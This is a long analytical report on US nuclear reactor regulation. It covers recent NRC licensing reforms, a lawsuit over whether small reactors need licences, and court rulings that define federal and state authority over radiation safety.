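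The NRC has proposed an even simpler route, called Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors of similar risk. An applicant would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). The average American receives that much from all sources in about a year and a half. The reactor could hold no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. Comments on the proposal closed on June 15, 2026.

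The NRC has completed some narrower changes, including an October 2026 rule that lets companies reuse test data and safety analysis from demonstration reactors already authorised by the Energy Department or the military. The NRC describes this as another way for applicants to show how their designs keep a reactor safe. Critics feared that the rule would let companies bypass civilian review. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports the agency's reply that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review". It is less certain that the agency has enough staff for such reviews. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had been losing its most experienced staff, and the White House wanted to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

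Hearings will also get shorter under a final rule that the NRC published on November 3, 2026. The rule sorts contested licensing cases into three tracks and gives the presiding officers firm deadlines. New commercial reactors usually fall on the slowest track, which is tied to an eighteen-month review, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rule applies to cases that the NRC announces on or after December 3, 2026. The agency dropped a proposal that would have made objectors argue the merits of their case before the agency decided whether to hear it.

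A rule published on November 17 also reduces the work of the safety advisory committee, which will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The NRC will no longer have to send it licence renewal applications. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

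Some developers are building their first reactors without an NRC licence, through a pilot programme in which the Energy Department reviews the safety of test reactors and authorises them to start. By July 2026, four advanced reactors had achieved a chain reaction with the department's authorisation. Commercial plants still need an NRC licence, as The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026) notes. The pilot replaces one federal safety reviewer with another, and the state where a reactor is built has no say in the review.

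### Do the smallest reactors need a licence?

In December 2024, Texas, Utah and the reactor company Last Energy sued the NRC in a federal court in Tyler, Texas, arguing that Congress had never required a licence for every reactor. Florida, Louisiana, the Arizona legislature and two more companies, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, joined the suit the following spring.

The plaintiffs' argument starts from the definition of a utilization facility. The 1946 definition covered "any equipment or device capable of making use of fissionable material". In 1954 Congress narrowed it to equipment that the Commission determines can use enough special nuclear material to matter for defence, or can use it in a way that would "affect the health and safety of the public". The Commission told Congress in 1954 that the new wording would let it exempt "certain small reactors". Less than two years later it issued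 the 1956 rule, which exempts none, and the plaintiffs say it never explained why.

The history helps the plaintiffs, but Congress also left the Commission to make the determination "by rule", and "affect" is a low threshold. A court could find that the agency must explain why it includes tiny reactors without finding that it must exempt any of them. The plaintiffs' best example is a five-watt reactor at Texas A&M University, barely enough to power a small LED bulb. It is harder to argue that the commercial designs are harmless. Last Energy's reactor would produce 20 megawatts of electricity, four million times as much. The company says that its sealed steel container leaves no credible way for radiation to escape, but licensing reviews exist to check engineering claims like this one.

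They also point to cost. Another developer, NuScale, spent over $500 million to get one design certified, and an operating power reactor paid an annual NRC fee of about $5.3 million in 2024. The complaint calls it "virtually impossible" to build a new commercial reactor in the United States. That claim looks less convincing now that the NRC has approved new reactors. It approved Kemmerer in March 2026 and, in November, four reactors that the chemical company Dow plans in Texas with the developer X-energy (Inside Climate News, *Dow gets approval for four advanced nuclear reactors in Texas*, 2026).

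The Justice Department, defending the NRC, mostly avoided the question of what Congress meant. It argued that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court and decades too late, and should have asked the NRC to change its rule. It added that Congress had accepted the agency's authority over microreactors in the ADVANCE Act. The plaintiffs cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision to argue that parties can challenge an old rule when it first injures them.

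No court has settled the point. The two sides obtained a pause in the suit in 2025 to negotiate. Florida's attorney general and Last Energy have also asked the NRC to declare that the company's design needs no licence, according to The State AG Report's *FL AG Energized About Reducing Regulatory Burdens On Nuclear Reactors*. Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026) reports that all the states have since filed to leave the suit, and that Last Energy applied for an NRC construction permit on October 20, 2026, despite its position that it needs no licence. That account cites no court filing and needs confirmation. If it is right, only the three companies remain in the suit.

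### Would lighter federal rules let the states back in?

Camacho (2025) reported in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* that if the plaintiffs won, states would probably regulate the reactors removed from the NRC's authority. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, warned of a "patchwork" of state rules. Michael Buschbacher, the companies' lawyer, disagreed, saying that the NRC would still define which designs were safe enough to be exempt from its licensing, so states would not have to decide that themselves.

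The fuel makes a full transfer of authority to the states even less likely. As the plaintiffs accept in their complaint, the owner of a reactor outside the definition of a utilization facility would still need a federal licence for the special nuclear material in it. Since 1959 Congress has let the Commission hand over regulation of such material to states only in quantities too small for a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Every working reactor contains at least that much. On the Eighth Circuit's reading, states have no authority over radiation hazards unless the Commission gives it to them by agreement. A state might therefore win the power to approve a small reactor's construction and still be unable to regulate the radiation from its core. Buschbacher conceded that federal rules on nuclear materials might have to change as well.

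The other reforms leave states even less room to act, because under all of them a federal body still decides whether the reactor is safe. The clearest example is Part 57, under which the NRC would separate low-risk reactors from the rest, much as the plaintiffs want, but would do so to give them a simpler licence. A state that restored the stricter procedure would be overruling a federal judgment that the simpler one is adequate.

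If the NRC stopped inspecting some class of reactors altogether, a state could argue that the federal government had left the field. The state could cite the Eighth Circuit, which said that courts should consider how pervasive federal regulation is "as carried into effect" by the agency as well as on paper. Supreme Court decisions on other subjects support both sides. In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1978), a case about oil tankers, the Court wrote that federal inaction can block state rules when it amounts to a ruling that no regulation is appropriate. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on motorboats did not block a lawsuit under state law.

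Nuclear reactors seem closer to the tankers than to the boats. Nobody may run a reactor until the NRC has approved it, whereas the Coast Guard had only declined to add a requirement for boats that anyone could already sell. In 1959 Congress also barred the Commission from giving up its authority over the construction and operation of reactors, and neither the President nor the NRC can repeal that ban. The states' argument would be stronger if Congress itself removed a class of reactors from the Act.

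For now, states that think the NRC is moving too fast have to make their case to the NRC. Oregon's energy department and New York's energy research authority objected to the October rule on reusing federal test data, and the NRC added language affirming that its safety standards had not changed. States can also seek to intervene in licensing hearings, and must do so if they want a court to review the licence. The November rule will give them less time to make their case.

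## How the Act divides authority between the federal government and the states

When Congress let private firms build reactors in 1954, it included a clause preserving state authority over electricity but did not include one about state safety law. In 1959 it added a procedure for states to take over regulating some nuclear materials, but not reactors. Courts later based much of their reasoning for exclusive federal control of radiation hazards on that procedure.

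### Electricity

Section 271 (42 U.S.C. § 2018) originally provided that nothing in the Act affected the authority of any federal, state or local agency over "the generation, sale, or transmission of electric power". State commissions therefore kept authority over a nuclear utility's retail prices and its need for new plants, while under section 272 (42 U.S.C. § 2019) the Federal Power Act governed its wholesale and interstate business. The Atomic Energy Commission had no power to judge whether a plant made economic sense, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought it "almost inconceivable" that Congress meant to leave such questions unregulated. In the Court's view, section 271 removed any doubt that they belonged to the states.

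Congress narrowed the clause in 1965. The Commission had wanted to run an overhead power line through Woodside, California, to a physics laboratory at Stanford. The town required such lines to go underground, and a federal appeals court had sided with the town. Congress limited section 271 to electricity from nuclear facilities that the Commission licenses, and added that the section gives no agency authority to "regulate, control, or restrict any activities of the Commission".

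Section 271 only preserves whatever authority an agency has from some other source. The word "generation" therefore does not by itself give states power over reactor safety, even though a nuclear plant generates electricity by running its reactor. A state that wanted to regulate reactor safety would still have to show that the rest of the Act had left it that power.

### Agreements with the states

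By the late 1950s the Commission was licensing radioisotopes for hospitals, factories and laboratories across the country. States already regulated X-ray machines and radium, which the Act did not cover. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's report on the 1959 bill, *Amendments to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1959), called the hazard from radioisotopes "local and limited" and compared it to the hazards that states were already handling. Congress responded by adding section 274 (42 U.S.C. § 2021) to the Act.

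Subsection (b) lets the Commission agree with a governor to stop regulating one or more kinds of material in that state. The state can take over byproduct material, source material, and special nuclear material in quantities too small to form a critical mass. While the agreement lasts, "the State shall have authority to regulate the materials" to protect the public from radiation.

Under subsection (c), the Commission must keep its authority over:

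- the construction and operation of reactors and other production or utilization facilities, and, since 1992, uranium enrichment plants;
- imports and exports of nuclear materials and facilities;
- disposal of nuclear waste at sea;
- disposal of any other nuclear waste that the Commission considers too hazardous to go ahead without its licence.

The Commission can also require manufacturers to get its licence before they transfer products containing nuclear material, even in a state with an agreement. It told Congress that makers of gauges and medical devices sold them nationwide and needed uniform rules. Under subsection (m), the Commission keeps its powers over defence, secrecy and the theft of special nuclear material.

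Under subsection (d), the governor must certify that the state's programme is adequate to protect public health and safety, and the Commission must then find that it is both adequate and compatible with its own. If both conditions are met, the Commission "shall" sign the agreement, so it cannot refuse merely because it would prefer to keep the work. Before signing, it must publish the proposed terms once a week for four weeks and take comments.

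Adequacy sets a minimum level of protection, but compatibility can also restrict a state that wants to be stricter. Suppose a state halved the radiation dose allowed for laboratory workers. Its workers would be better protected, but employers operating in several states would face different limits, and the state's programme might fail the compatibility test. The Joint Committee wanted state standards to be identical to federal ones or compatible with them. It struck the words "to the extent feasible" from the Commission's duty to coordinate the two, citing testimony that conflicting standards would hinder industry and endanger the public.

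The Commission can take its authority back under subsection (j). It may suspend or end all or part of an agreement if this is necessary to protect public health and safety, after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The committee described this as a reserve power for "extraordinary circumstances". Congress later added a second ground, a state's failure to meet the requirements of section 274, and told the Commission to review the agreements periodically. In 1980 Congress also allowed the Commission to suspend an agreement temporarily without a hearing in an emergency if the state has not acted within a reasonable time. The suspension lasts only as long as the emergency, and the Commission may do only what is needed to contain the danger.

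States without an agreement can still take part. Under subsection (i), the Commission can train state officials and arrange for them to carry out inspections on its behalf. When a company applies for a licence that only the Commission can issue, subsection (l) entitles the state to notice and a chance to offer evidence, question witnesses and advise the Commission. The state need not take a position on the application, and the Commission makes the decision.

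### A hospital in Connecticut

Forty states now have agreements with the NRC. Connecticut became the fortieth on September 30, 2025, when the NRC transferred 104 licences to it (Nuclear News, *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material*, 2025). Indiana applied in May 2026 to become the forty-first and would take over regulation of nearly 200 users of radioactive materials (ExchangeMonitor, *Indiana sets out to become an NRC agreement state*, 2026).

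Agreement States do most of the country's licensing of nuclear materials. The NRC (2026) estimated in March that they were responsible for 14,916 of 16,740 licences, or about 89 percent. Texas was responsible for 1,323 licences, and the NRC still had 40 there, partly because federal agencies stay under the NRC. In Wyoming, the state was responsible for 14 and the NRC for 70, because the state had taken over uranium milling but not ordinary medical and industrial uses.

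Suppose a hospital in Hartford treats brain tumours with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal made by exposing ordinary cobalt to neutrons in a reactor. Cobalt-60 made this way is byproduct material, so until the end of September 2025 the hospital needed an NRC licence to hold it. Under an agreement with the NRC, Connecticut's environment department now handles licensing, inspection and enforcement, according to Connecticut House Democrats' *CT Becomes 40th U.S. NRC Agreement State* (2025). If inspectors find that the hospital's shielding is too thin, the department can order it to stop treating patients until it fixes the problem. The state was already responsible for the hospital's X-ray machine before the agreement, and it still is.

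The NRC keeps some control over the hospital's cobalt. If the hospital buys a new source from a Canadian supplier, federal rules govern the import. The NRC can also require the manufacturer to hold a federal licence to sell the treatment machine. If a source leaked and the state did nothing, the NRC could temporarily suspend the relevant part of the agreement and respond to the leak in the state's place.

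Cobalt-60 also forms in the metal parts of power reactors. The NRC kept control of the two operating reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, so the state can limit the hospital's use of cobalt-60 but not the amount in Millstone's discharges. Connecticut could not gain that power through a broader agreement, because subsection (c) forbids the NRC to give it up.

### Why a procedure for ceding power implies exclusivity

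Section 274 does not call federal authority exclusive, but its requirements suggest that it is. If Connecticut could already have regulated the hospital's cobalt for radiation safety, it is hard to see why it needed the governor's certification, the Commission's findings and a signed agreement. The Eighth Circuit considered exclusive federal authority an "inescapable implication" when it ruled against Minnesota in 1971. It also pointed out that Congress wrote of "discontinuance" of the Commission's authority and recognised state authority only during an agreement. Neither choice would make sense if states already shared that authority.

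The court cited *Guss v. Utah Labor Relations Board* (1957), a labour case with a similar procedure. Congress had allowed the National Labor Relations Board to cede certain disputes to state agencies by agreement. Utah's labour board had no such agreement but heard a dispute that the federal board had declined as too small. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could get jurisdiction only through an agreement, even though this meant that neither board would hear the case.

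Congress changed that result in September 1959 by letting states hear the labour disputes that the federal board declined. It passed section 274 the same month but included no similar provision for radiation hazards. Members had reason to know how courts might read a procedure for ceding federal authority to states, and that they could prevent that reading by adding a sentence to the statute.

An agreement would have been useful even if states already shared power over radiation. Without one, a hospital would have two regulators, and the Commission needed permission from Congress to withdraw. On this reading, Congress was setting the conditions for ending federal regulation, not for allowing state regulation. But this reading makes the sentence recognising state authority during an agreement redundant, since the state would already have had that authority.

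The inference is more direct for materials than for reactors. Subsection (c) requires the Commission to "retain authority and responsibility" over reactors, and Minnesota argued that this only prevented the Commission from giving up its authority and did not prevent the state from regulating too. The words alone allow that reading, but it would produce an odd result. A state would need federal approval to regulate a hospital's cobalt but could regulate a power reactor, which Congress considered far more dangerous, without that approval.

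### Does subsection (k) ban anything?

Subsection (k) provides that nothing "in this section" affects state or local authority "to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The Joint Committee explained that states could keep regulating the Commission's licensees for "manifold health, safety, and economic purposes". A state can therefore enforce its fire code at a nuclear plant, or limit how much the plant's cooling water warms a river.

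The Eighth Circuit also inferred from the clause that states had not kept their power over radiation hazards. If they had, the court reasoned, excluding those hazards from the state authority Congress was preserving would have been "meaningless and unnecessary".

The reply depends on the words "in this section", which limit subsection (k) to the interpretation of section 274. The subsection itself prohibits nothing. Congress declined to protect state authority over radiation from the effects of section 274, but it left open what those effects were. A court would have to find any ban in the licensing provisions of 1954 or in the rest of section 274.

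This reply is right about what subsection (k) does on its own, but it also counts against reading the clause as a source of state power. A federal appeals court had read sections 271 and 274(k) together as authorising states to regulate nuclear plants for purposes other than radiation safety. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court read subsection (k) more narrowly, as limiting the effect of section 274 and not as granting power to the states. It still found the clause useful evidence that Congress understood radiation hazards to be a federal matter and other concerns to be state matters.

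Subsections (c) and (k) also differ in that (c) lists activities, such as building a reactor, while (k) refers to purposes. A state rule can therefore regulate an activity listed in (c) for a purpose that (k) leaves to the states. For example, a zoning law that keeps all large industrial buildings out of a historic district would affect where a company builds a reactor, but for reasons other than radiation. Environmental Law Reporter's *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* (1979) describes a California judge's worry that if only the stated purpose mattered, states could evade federal decisions by relabelling their safety laws. The commentary still suggests that purely land-use rules might survive preemption.

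### The exclusion that Congress left out

Congress considered several ways to divide authority before it settled on section 274. In 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson proposed letting the Commission sign agreements with states that would set out the responsibilities of each. Representative Carl Durham's bill of the same year would have given the states more authority. It would have directed the Commission to transfer health and safety jurisdiction to a state within six months after its governor certified that the state had a competent agency.

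The Commission's 1957 bill would have gone furthest towards shared control, by letting states adopt and enforce radiation standards for the Commission's licensees as long as these were "not in conflict" with federal standards. Under the bill, a state could probably have set a stricter limit than the federal one if a plant could meet both. The Commission had dropped the idea by 1959, when it proposed the system of agreements instead.

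The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy endorsed the change in its report of September 1, 1959. The committee did not intend "to leave any room for the exercise of dual or concurrent jurisdiction" over radiation hazards from the materials the Act covers. A given material would be regulated by the Commission or by the state, "but not by both". Reactors would remain the Commission's "exclusive responsibility". The committee called the law interim and thought Congress might want to revisit it in about five years, as states became more capable.

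The statute contains none of these statements about exclusivity. The draft of subsection (k) began with a sentence that let states regulate radiation hazards from nuclear materials only under an agreement with the Commission. The committee deleted it "as unnecessary", explaining that a state would need an agreement "with or without this sentence".

At hearings in May, the committee's counsel, David Toll, had also asked whether the bill should expressly reserve reactors to the federal government. He pointed out that Minnesota was already trying to license them and had no indication from Washington whether it could. Robert Lowenstein, a lawyer for the Commission, answered that the bill made preemption fairly apparent, but that defining where it began and ended was "practically impossible". He preferred to leave the details to the courts. Durham at first objected that Congress should define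 "what is our field and what is their field", but then accepted that the bill did so.

Judge Martin Van Oosterhout, who dissented in the Eighth Circuit case, thought the omission was decisive because Congress knew how to write an express exclusion, had heard a specific request for one and had not enacted it. He would have required an unmistakable statement in the text before displacing a state health law, and he thought ambiguous legislative history could not substitute for one.

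The majority of the court relied on the committee's report, which the committee had approved unanimously. The Commission, which sponsored the bill, held the same view of the bill's effect. The majority also counted the abandoned 1957 bill against Minnesota, because Congress had been presented with a plan for dual regulation and had chosen a different one. On this account, the drafters left the sentence out only because they thought they had already made the point.

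The deletion is poor evidence that Congress wanted to preserve state power, because the committee explained that it thought the sentence redundant. But that explanation depends on the committee's belief that the 1954 Act had already excluded the states, which was the question in dispute. A committee's opinion in 1959 about what an earlier Congress did is weaker evidence than a law enacted in 1959. The federal case is therefore strongest when it combines the committee's report with the text of section 274, which makes full sense only if the committee's belief was correct.

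The Commission later wrote its interpretation into its regulations, which from May 1969 stated that even states with agreements could not regulate nuclear plants, or their discharges, for radiological safety. In *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1970), a federal trial judge in Minnesota thought this interpretation deserved "much weight". The Commission had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it had held the same position since at least the 1959 hearings.

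### The powers Congress gave back

The Minnesota trial judge added that if federal control proved inadequate, Congress could relinquish its authority to the states. Congress did so for radioactive air pollution in the Clean Air Act Amendments of August 1977, which defined "air pollutant" to include radioactive substances, including source, byproduct and special nuclear material. Section 116 of the Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. § 7416) lets states set their own emission limits as long as these are no weaker than the federal ones. Together these provisions created floor preemption for radioactive air emissions, including those from nuclear power plants.

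Section 122 of the Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. § 7422) gave the Environmental Protection Agency two years to decide whether radioactive emissions endangered public health. The agency listed radionuclides, or radioactive atoms, as a hazardous air pollutant in December 1979. Section 122 also lets the NRC block a state or federal air standard at a facility it regulates if it finds, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that applying the standard there would endanger public health or safety. The President then has ninety days to overrule the NRC.

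The NRC can veto a state limit because it creates danger, but not because it is expensive to meet. Suppose a state allows a reactor to release only a tenth of the radioactive gas that federal rules permit. If the operator can comply by installing costly filters, the NRC has no ground for a veto. But if the limit would stop the operator from venting gas to relieve dangerous pressure in an accident, the NRC could block it.

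Congress did not make the same change to the federal water pollution law. In *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court had held that this law did not cover nuclear materials regulated under the Atomic Energy Act. Minnesota's permit had limited both the gases and the liquids a plant could release. After 1977 a state could set such limits on radioactive gases under the Clean Air Act, but it still had no comparable authority over radioactive liquids.

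When Congress revised the Clean Air Act in 1990, it excused the Environmental Protection Agency from setting radionuclide standards for NRC licensees where the NRC's programme already protected the public with an ample margin of safety. It also confirmed that states could adopt stricter limits.

Congress has also allowed stricter state rules for uranium mill tailings, but only within the system of agreements. Since 1978, Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, has required states that regulate tailings to adopt standards that are "more stringent" than the federal ones or, as far as practicable, equivalent to them. In 1983 Congress let these states adopt alternatives suited to local geology, climate and water, if the NRC finds that they provide at least equivalent protection.

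In 1992, after the NRC had proposed to stop regulating some waste with very low radioactivity, Congress added a narrower provision, section 276 (42 U.S.C. § 2023). It lets states regulate the disposal or off-site burning of low-level waste on the basis of its radiation hazard if the NRC exempts that waste from its own rules.

These laws support both sides of the argument. Congress wrote each of them as a specific permission, which would have had little purpose if states had always been free to regulate radiation hazards. But in 1977 Congress was willing to accept different radiation limits in different states, even for reactors, which weakens the claim that nuclear power requires one national standard for every release. The case for exclusive federal authority therefore rests more on what Congress enacted than on anything special about radiation.

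## Why courts held that nuclear safety is an occupied field

In three main cases, courts decided which parts of the Act barred states from regulating radiation safety. In 1971 the Eighth Circuit ruled against Minnesota's limits on a nuclear plant's discharges. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court described the occupied field while upholding a California moratorium on new plants, and in 2019 it marked a limit of the field by upholding Virginia's ban on uranium mining. The judges relied most on section 274 and the licensing system, and hardly at all on federal ownership of nuclear fuel.

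### Minnesota's limits on discharges

The Northern States Power Company built its Monticello plant on the Mississippi, forty miles north of Minneapolis and St. Paul. In May 1969 the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency gave the company a waste permit that limited the radioactivity of the plant's liquid and gaseous discharges and required monitoring. The state threatened criminal sanctions if the company violated the permit. The company sued that August, asking the courts to declare that Minnesota had no authority over radioactive waste from the plant.

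The Eighth Circuit called the state's limits "substantially more stringent" than the Commission's. It gave no figures for either and needed none, because the two sides had agreed not to dispute whether either standard protected the public adequately. They had also agreed on how difficult it would be to comply with the permit. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the plant could not begin operating without violating some of the permit's conditions, possibly even during testing. To try to comply, the company would have had to alter the plant substantially and order specially designed equipment.

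Chief Judge Devitt of the district court ruled for the company in December 1970. He thought that Congress had not made its intent about preemption clear in the 1954 Act but had done so in 1959, when it required the Commission to retain authority over reactors under section 274(c). Minnesota had relied on a 1963 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court let California apply its own maturity test to avocados because there was no "unambiguous congressional mandate" to displace it. Devitt found such a mandate in section 274(c). In case a higher court disagreed, he added that Congress had also preempted the state's limits by implication. One of his reasons was that Congress had required, not merely allowed, the Commission to run a comprehensive licensing programme.

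The Eighth Circuit affirmed his ruling by two votes to one, but relied on implication alone. It accepted that no provision of the Act expressly made federal authority exclusive, and that a company could obey both sets of limits by meeting the stricter one. It then set out four factors for deciding whether Congress had nevertheless excluded the states:

- what Congress intended, judging by the statute and its legislative history;
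- how pervasive federal regulation is, both in the statute and as the agency carries it out;
- whether the subject needs a single national rule;
- whether the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The court focused mostly on the first factor. It drew its main inferences from section 274: the agreement procedure in subsection (b), the reservation of reactors in subsection (c) and the mention of radiation hazards in subsection (k). It read these provisions in light of the 1954 Act, in which Congress opened the federal monopoly to licensed private firms but made no provision for giving the states control over radiation hazards. The court reasoned that the federal government kept whatever control Congress had not given away.

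Minnesota argued that it was only regulating pollution, as states had always done, and that a rule about what leaves a plant need not interfere with the plant itself. The court rejected this as a "microcosmic approach". Robert Lowenstein, the Commission's lawyer, had told Congress in 1959 that a reactor's discharges depended on its design, construction and operating procedures, so the Commission could not regulate them separately. The company and the state had also agreed that waste requirements affect the design and cost of reactors. This is the most persuasive part of the opinion, because section 274(c) refers only to the "construction and operation" of reactors. Those words cover a discharge limit if it is in practice a rule about how to build and run a reactor.

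On pervasiveness, the court quoted a treatise on atomic law that described the licensing scheme as probably more pervasive than any the Supreme Court had considered in comparable cases. The court called this "further evidence" because it had already found the strongest proof in the statute and its history. On uniformity and obstruction, it reasoned that Congress had told the Commission to balance safety against industrial progress, and that a state that looked only at safety might be so protective that it would "unnecessarily stultify" nuclear power.

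Judge Van Oosterhout, dissenting, accepted that Congress had taken complete control of licensing and that a state could not weaken the federal standards. He disagreed with the majority only about whether a state could add stricter ones, so he would have read the Act as floor preemption. He pointed out that the Act did not expressly exclude the states, and that they already controlled other kinds of pollution from nuclear plants, which made a single regulator for all of a plant's pollution impossible. Congress had also recognised in several newer environmental laws that states had a significant interest in protecting their surroundings. By 1971 the Commission's own rules required companies with construction permits to observe applicable state environmental standards.

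He also objected that the trial judge had refused to hear testimony on whether Minnesota's limits were reasonable. Without that evidence, he argued, no court could decide whether the limits would hold back nuclear power. This is a good answer to the majority's worry about overprotective states, but it does not answer the field argument, because if Congress has occupied a field, even reasonable state rules are preempted.

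The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the ruling against Minnesota in 1972 without writing an opinion. It later explained that a summary affirmance like this does not adopt the lower court's reasoning.

### California's moratorium on new plants

The U.S. Supreme Court gave its reasons eleven years later, in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). In 1976 California had stopped certifying new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. It also required the commission to check, plant by plant, that there would be enough room to store spent fuel in the meantime. Two utilities challenged both requirements in 1978. The trial judge struck them down, but the federal appeals court upheld the moratorium and thought it too early to rule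 on the storage requirement. The Supreme Court agreed on both points.

Justice Byron White, writing for seven of the nine justices, noted that states had regulated electric utilities for decades, deciding whether customers needed a new plant and what they should pay. The Court therefore presumed that Congress had left these powers alone unless a purpose to override them was "clear and manifest". Nuclear technology, however, had been a federal monopoly until 1954, when Congress gave the Commission exclusive power to license nuclear materials. States had no tradition of regulating reactor safety, so the presumption gave them little support on safety.

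White found the same division in section 274. Congress had let the Commission cede limited powers over materials, but the powers over reactors in subsection (c) stayed "exclusively" with the Commission. He cited committee reports for this last point, since the subsection does not use the word "exclusively". In his view, subsection (k) underscored a distinction between safety and other purposes that Congress had already drawn in 1954.

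He concluded that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", except for limited powers that Congress had expressly given the states. His examples were the agreements under section 274, the authority over radioactive air pollution that Congress gave states in 1977, and some control over the siting of plants under a 1980 law. Any other state rule within the field is invalid if the federal Act regulates the matter "in any way".

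This sentence describes a wider field than the Eighth Circuit had. That court's holding concerned the construction and operation of nuclear plants, including their discharges. White wrote of "nuclear safety concerns", which could also cover a state's reasons for not wanting a plant at all. California had argued that, although it could not regulate a reactor's safety, it could refuse new reactors until the federal government satisfied the state's safety concerns. The Court rejected this argument on three grounds. A ban based on safety would fall within the occupied field. It would contradict the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1977 decision to keep licensing reactors even though nobody had solved the disposal problem. And it would defeat Congress's aim of making nuclear technology safe enough for widespread use.

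California's moratorium survived because the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that its purpose was economic. A committee of the state assembly had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". If spent fuel had nowhere to go, storage pools would fill up, costs would become unpredictable and reactors might have to shut down. The state also left federal officials to decide whether a disposal method was safe, and checked only that they had approved one.

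The utilities doubted this account, first because the law included no test of what disposal would cost. White replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government had chosen a disposal method. The utilities also argued that California already had a utilities commission that could turn down uneconomic plants one at a time. White answered that the legislature could settle the question for all plants at once because it did not vary between them. Finally, the utilities pointed out that the legislature had passed the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that openly cited the danger to the state's land and people. White responded that voters had rejected Proposition 15.

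He did not claim that these answers proved the California legislators' true motive. He thought searching for one was unsatisfactory, because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. He also thought it pointless in this case, since a state could stop new plants anyway by finding, in one proceeding after another, that it did not need them. If states misused that power, Congress could take it away.

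The moratorium did not conflict with federal law either. The NRC had decided that it was safe to keep building reactors, but neither it nor Congress had required anyone to build one. Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, though not "at all costs". It also seemed to have chosen not to override California. In 1982 the Senate had passed a bill declaring that any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology was satisfied. The House removed that language, and the member managing the bill said this was "to insure that there be no preemption".

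Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that the moratorium was valid but objected to White's view of bans based on safety. He thought Congress had occupied a narrower field, how to build and operate a nuclear plant to protect people from radiation. In his view, a state could still decide whether to have a plant for any reason, including fear of a meltdown. The NRC judges whether a reactor is safe enough, but it does not compare reactors with coal plants or dams. If states could not consider the danger when choosing between them, he argued, no public body would, and the decision would fall to the utility that wanted to build.

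Blackmun also saw a weakness in the majority's third ground. A moratorium delays nuclear power by the same amount whatever its motive, so a safety ban obstructs the federal aim no more than an economic one. That seems right, and it leaves the majority's view resting mostly on the claim that Congress had occupied the field. He pointed out that the Court did not have to decide whether a safety ban would be preempted, since it had found California's purpose to be economic. Blackmun disagreed with the majority about how far the field extends, but all nine justices accepted that states could not set radiation safety rules for how companies build and run reactors.

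### Virginia's ban on uranium mining

In the late 1970s, prospectors found the country's largest known uranium deposit, about 119 million pounds of ore, under Coles Hill in southern Virginia. The state legislature banned uranium mining for a year in 1982, then extended the ban until it set up a permit system, which it never did. When rising prices made the deposit attractive again, a company called Virginia Uranium lobbied for repeal, failed, and sued.

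Section 62 was a problem for the company because federal licensing under it begins only after someone has removed the ore from the ground. Its lawyers therefore argued that Virginia's real aim in banning mining was to stop the milling and tailings storage that would follow. The company planned to do both close to the mine, and the NRC regulates the radiation hazards of both. Because Virginia had asked the court to dismiss the case at the outset, it accepted this account of its motive for the time being, though it denied having admitted anything.

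In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining by a vote of six to three. The six justices split evenly between two opinions, so no single set of reasons had a majority.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, looked to the Act's text and structure to decide what the field covered. Congress had given the NRC power over nearly every stage of the fuel cycle except mining. It had let the agency regulate uranium mining on federal land, and had provided that the government could gain control of a private deposit by buying or condemning the land. Section 274 did not extend federal power to mining either, since it only let the NRC share powers it already had. Gorsuch calculated that the Court would have to delete thirteen words from subsection (k) and add two to make it forbid what Virginia had done.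 That reading would also have had a strange result, since neither the states nor, most likely, the federal government could have regulated the radiation hazards of private uranium mines.

Gorsuch also wanted courts to avoid examining state legislators' motives. In most field preemption cases, he wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's lead opinion, judges had asked "what the State did, not why it did it". He warned that if courts examined motives, they might have to question legislators under oath, and legislators would learn to hide their reasons. Judges could also uphold one state's law and strike down an identical law in another. He would consider a state's purpose only if its law regulated an activity covered by section 274, such as building a reactor. This was hard to reconcile with the 1983 decision, in which the Court examined California's purpose even though the state claimed to be deciding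 only whether to have new plants. Gorsuch acknowledged that the earlier Court "may have made more of state legislative purposes" than the Act allowed, and declined to go further.

He was just as sceptical of inferring preemption from Congress's purposes. Members who voted for the Act may have wanted to promote nuclear power, make it safe, or balance the two, and they probably disagreed about the details. A judge who displaced state law to serve an aim Congress never enacted might upset the compromise that got the Act passed.

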